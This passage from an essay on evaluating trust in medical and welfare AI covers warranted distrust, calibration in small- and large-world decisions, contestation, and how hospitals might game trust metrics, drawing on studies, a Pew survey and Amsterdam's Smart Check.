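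The habit of distrust can also spread to situations where it does no good. Brennan imagines an engineer, Rabia, who survives two decades of sexist colleagues by refusing to take friendliness at face value. She eventually starts her own firm, but she cannot confide in her friends. Brennan quotes Annette Baier, who thought that few fates were worse than "sustained self-protective self-paralyzing generalized distrust" and that giving others the benefit of the doubt might be the better policy, despite its serious drawbacks. That advice is easier to follow for people who would suffer little if their trust were misplaced.

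Brennan thinks sceptics also need "steadfastness", the resolve to keep distrusting despite some evidence that they are mistaken. Sceptics with too little of it are easily won over by empty signs of trustworthiness, while those with too much fail to notice when an institution has really changed. A patient can be steadfast and still meet the evidence test of warrant, which requires people to respond to what they learn, if she gives little weight to evidence that a hospital can easily stage, such as a new slogan, and more to evidence it cannot, such as a regulator's findings.

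Some people benefit from distrusting others. Brennan's example is Amari, a data analyst who is happier and more productive because he stays out of his company's factional disputes. But Amari can do most of his work alone, while a patient depends on others for treatment. For most people in her position, warranted distrust is a sign that others should remove the conditions that make it necessary. An evaluator could measure the burden of distrust by asking patients how much time they spend checking what the hospital does and what care they put off because they are wary of it.

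### Decisions without a known right answer

Calibration also needs a standard to measure trust against. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol distinguished small-world problems, in which a person knows the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which she may not know what could happen or even what she wants. They argue that researchers have carried calibration over from small worlds, such as operating industrial machinery, to large ones where its assumptions fail. Calibration assumes a fixed decision with settled goals and options, as well as the known right answer and stable benchmark mentioned earlier.

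Medical and welfare decisions vary in how well they meet these conditions.

| Decision | Known right answer | Stable benchmark | Fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this patient have diabetic eye disease? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How urgently does this patient need care? | Partly, from later outcomes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Should this patient have a risky operation? | Often no | Often no | Often no |
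| Do this applicant's savings exceed the legal limit? | Yes | Yes, until the law changes | Yes |
| Is this welfare application worth investigating? | Only by a chosen standard | No, because applicants may adapt | Disputed |

The eye test comes closest to a small-world problem. In a clinical trial that judged it against what happened to patients, it identified 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A patient can use figures like these to decide how far to trust her result, provided they hold for people like her. The decision about a risky operation is different because the patient has to weigh a longer life against months of pain, and talking to a chatbot may change how much she values each. If it does, we can no longer judge its advice by the goals she started with.

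The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official Dutch entry on Amsterdam's Smart Check, describes the model as helping staff determine whether a welfare application was "research-worthy", meaning worth investigating. Unlike some welfare questions, this one has no purely factual answer, because it depends on how many intrusive investigations the city thinks a recovered payment is worth. The Participation Council doubted that the city should screen applicants this way at all.

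Benk and Sokol add that following advice is only one way of coping with uncertainty. Their hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. A patient might likewise try a treatment for a week or get a second opinion. An experiment that only lets her accept or reject the AI's advice would miss both options.

They claim only that researchers use calibration where it does not belong, not that trust is irrelevant. Defenders of warranted trust can accept this, because calibration is only one test of warrant. A welfare applicant can have excellent evidence that an agency ignores complaints even if nobody can say which applications deserved investigation. Large-world decisions also contain small-world commitments. For example, the question of whether the surgeon told the patient that she could do without the operation has a right answer, even though the decision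 about the operation may not.

### Measuring trustworthiness and leaving trust to people

Evaluators could avoid some of these difficulties by not measuring trust. A system's effects on people depend on the system and its operator, so evaluators should examine those. The operator can improve its conduct, but people should decide for themselves whether to trust it. No evaluator has the authority to declare a community's distrust mistaken, least of all one the institution pays. On this view, the hospital's auditor should publish how well the tool and the hospital serve Group B, and let the group decide whether to trust them.

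*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* gives an example that supports this restraint. A health insurer uses software to predict customers' future illnesses and raises their premiums accordingly. Even if independent agencies have certified that the software meets every requirement, customers may reasonably distrust it because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate their risks, whether or not it does so. They may also believe that no machine should make such a decision. Neither concern is about a defect that certification could have found, so an evaluator could not use the certificate to dismiss the distrust.

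The premise about authority is too broad, though, because evaluators can correct beliefs about facts without claiming any authority over the decision to trust. If an auditor finds that the triage tool is right for 90% of Group B, anyone who thinks it is wrong half the time is mistaken, and the auditor should tell them. Keeping quiet out of respect would leave them worse equipped to decide. But the auditor cannot conclude that they ought to accept the tool, since they may have more to lose from an error or object to how the hospital uses their records.

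A further, practical objection is that a hospital could meet all of this view's requirements by putting an excellent audit on a web page that nobody in Group B reads, while patients went without a useful tool. Defenders can reply that an institution is not trustworthy to people who cannot get good evidence about it, which is close to Grasswick's position. Evaluators would then have to check whether the evidence had reached Group B by asking its members what they had heard and whether they believed it. That is sensible, but it brings back much of the trust measurement that the view was meant to avoid.

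### Protecting distrust and the power to contest

The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy argues that distrust, which she defines as the confident belief that others will not act justly, is valuable to a democracy. Matthes (2015), in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, explains that she sees it as a check on abuses of power because it moves people to resist them. She bases her account on Martin Luther King Jr., who distrusted white moderates because they professed support for civil rights but did not join his civil disobedience.

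Institutions sometimes treat people unjustly and fail to notice it in their own reviews. People who distrust an institution refuse its AI systems, complain and organise, which can stop an injustice even when nobody can calculate how accurate a system is or agree on what the right decision would have been. Evaluators should therefore stop treating distrust as a defect and ask whether people can refuse a system safely and get its decisions changed.

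Matthes agrees that distrust has political value but doubts that Krishnamurthy's definition captures it. Someone can believe that an institution is unjust and still rely on it, as a welfare applicant might if she were certain that the agency would treat her unfairly but filled in the form anyway. This may lead to apathy instead of resistance. Matthes prefers Hawley's account, in which distrust includes a decision not to rely on someone to keep a commitment. It also helps separate fitting distrust from the corrupt kind. King could point to a commitment to equal treatment under the law, but a white citizen who distrusted other white people for failing to favour their own race would have no such commitment to cite.

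That distinction is useful to an evaluator, who can ask which commitment the person complaining believes the hospital has broken. But a patient may have to rely on the tool when the next emergency department is two hours away. If she complains about it afterwards, she still seems to distrust it.

Distrust can also delay tools that would help people, but the *Healthy Distrust* paper argues that AI's record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies taking time to deliberate about many current uses. This argument is more persuasive for software that looks for welfare fraud than for the eye test, because patients can lose their sight if testing is delayed.

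Scepticism also may not make people better at spotting errors. Ingrid Scharlau, who co-wrote *Healthy Distrust*, helped to test this in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). In the study, 131 people classified images, for example as real photographs or fakes, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. They accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the other participants, and about 85% of the right advice, compared with 86%. In a more detailed analysis, the instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most, and the group that received it benefited less from right advice.

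The experiment's stakes were low, and a single instruction is a poor substitute for years of experience with an institution. The argument for contestation also doesn't require making people more suspicious. But the experiment is a reason to doubt that suspicion alone protects people. They also need a way to check their suspicions. In the assistant experiments, people who noticed errors kept trusting the assistant when no authority confirmed that they were right. A complaints office that investigated and reported back could tell people whether their suspicions were right or wrong.

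### People who have no choice

Many people feel that they cannot act on their trust or distrust, though much of this debate assumes they can. In a Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026, 53% of US adults said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare, and 63% wanted more say, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. Pew also found that 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them when using AI.

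Like Black adults, Asian adults (42%) and Hispanic adults (40%) were less likely than white adults to say they lacked control. So the survey does not show that feeling powerless over AI is concentrated in groups that institutions have harmed.

If a patient cannot refuse an AI triage tool, her acceptance is not evidence that she trusts it. Calibrated trust is also less useful to her. Learning that the tool is right 60% of the time instead of 90% would normally be a reason to ask for a nurse. If no nurse is available, the knowledge may frighten her, though it can still help, for example by prompting her to bring a relative or join a complaint. Many people don't know whether a provider uses AI, so they cannot calibrate their trust in it.

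*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* analyses this position using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which comes from a person's own decision, and danger, which comes from outside. A hospital that buys a triage tool takes a risk, but its patients face a danger because they had no part in the decision. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so the paper concludes that it is meaningless to expect people in this position to trust AI. That overstates the point, since a patient without a choice can still hope or doubt that the hospital will keep its commitments to her. But it would be odd for the hospital to ask for her trust when her answer makes no difference.

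When people cannot opt out of an AI system, evaluators should concentrate on how it treats them and whether anyone can overturn its decisions. A welfare applicant who cannot avoid screening still benefits if she can see her score and have an independent person correct it.

### How an institution could game each target

Once a hospital's funding or a manager's bonus depends on a measure, someone will look for the cheapest way to improve it.

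| Target | Cheap way to look better | Partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Make refusal slow or embarrassing | Count acceptance only where refusing is easy |
| Calibrated trust | Publicise the tool's faults without fixing them | Require a minimum standard of performance |
| Trustworthiness | Choose easy tests and leave out badly served groups | Let those groups help write the tests in advance |
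| Power to contest | Open an appeals office that rarely changes anything | Have outsiders re-examine a sample of decisions |

The power to contest is especially hard to score, because a low number of appeals, like a low number of complaints, is ambiguous. A high success rate is ambiguous too, since a hospital could achieve it by making many obvious mistakes and correcting only those that patients report. Outsiders such as rival vendors might also exploit the process by organising complaints against a good tool to keep it out of the hospital.

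A hospital will find it harder to fake trustworthiness if the auditor chooses the cases and the affected people help choose the standard. Improving what the auditor will measure may then be easier than faking it. The hospital could still neglect anything the agreed tests don't cover. Measuring patients' trust alongside performance makes this neglect easier to notice, because their reasons for distrust may concern something the tests left out.

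### Verdicts on three cases

The four views agree on the easy case of a good tool that people trust for good reasons. They disagree about the others.

| Aim | Good tool, distrusted | Bad tool, trusted | Bad tool, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise acceptance | Failure: persuade people | Success, unless the tool must first pass a test | Failure: persuade people, unless the tool must first pass a test |
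| Warranted trust | Failure: give people better grounds | Failure: warn people and fix the tool | Trust is calibrated, but the tool still needs fixing |
| Trustworthiness alone | Success: publish the results | Failure: fix the tool | Failure: fix the tool |
| Protect distrust | Acceptable if people can refuse safely | Failure: find out why nobody objects | Success only if the distrust changes something |

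Advocates of acceptance are right that people can be harmed by distrusting a good tool. Some people who refuse the eye test, for example, will go blind needlessly. Publishing the evaluation results is a start, but it isn't enough for people who never see them or have reason to doubt the publisher. The best approach here is to aim for warranted trust by providing evidence from a source the community believes and making the test easy to get. People who still refuse are entitled to do so.

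Trust in a bad tool is the most dangerous case because it produces few signs of trouble. People who trust a tool seldom complain about it, so protecting their power to complain achieves little by itself. They may also be slow to notice that the tool has become worse. Peters and Scharlau found no substantial fall in reported trust when the accuracy of advice dropped from 90% to 75%. Reported trust fell only after accuracy dropped further, to 60% and then 45%. Protecting these people therefore requires testing the tool directly, whether or not anyone distrusts it.

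When people distrust a bad tool, acceptance is the worst target, because persuading them to accept the tool would expose more people to its errors. A calibration score wouldn't show that anything needs to change, because people's trust already matches the tool's trustworthiness. The tool needs to be fixed or withdrawn, and distrust is useful to the extent that it brings this about. Amsterdam's Participation Council distrusted Smart Check from the start, but the city still tried the model on real applicants.
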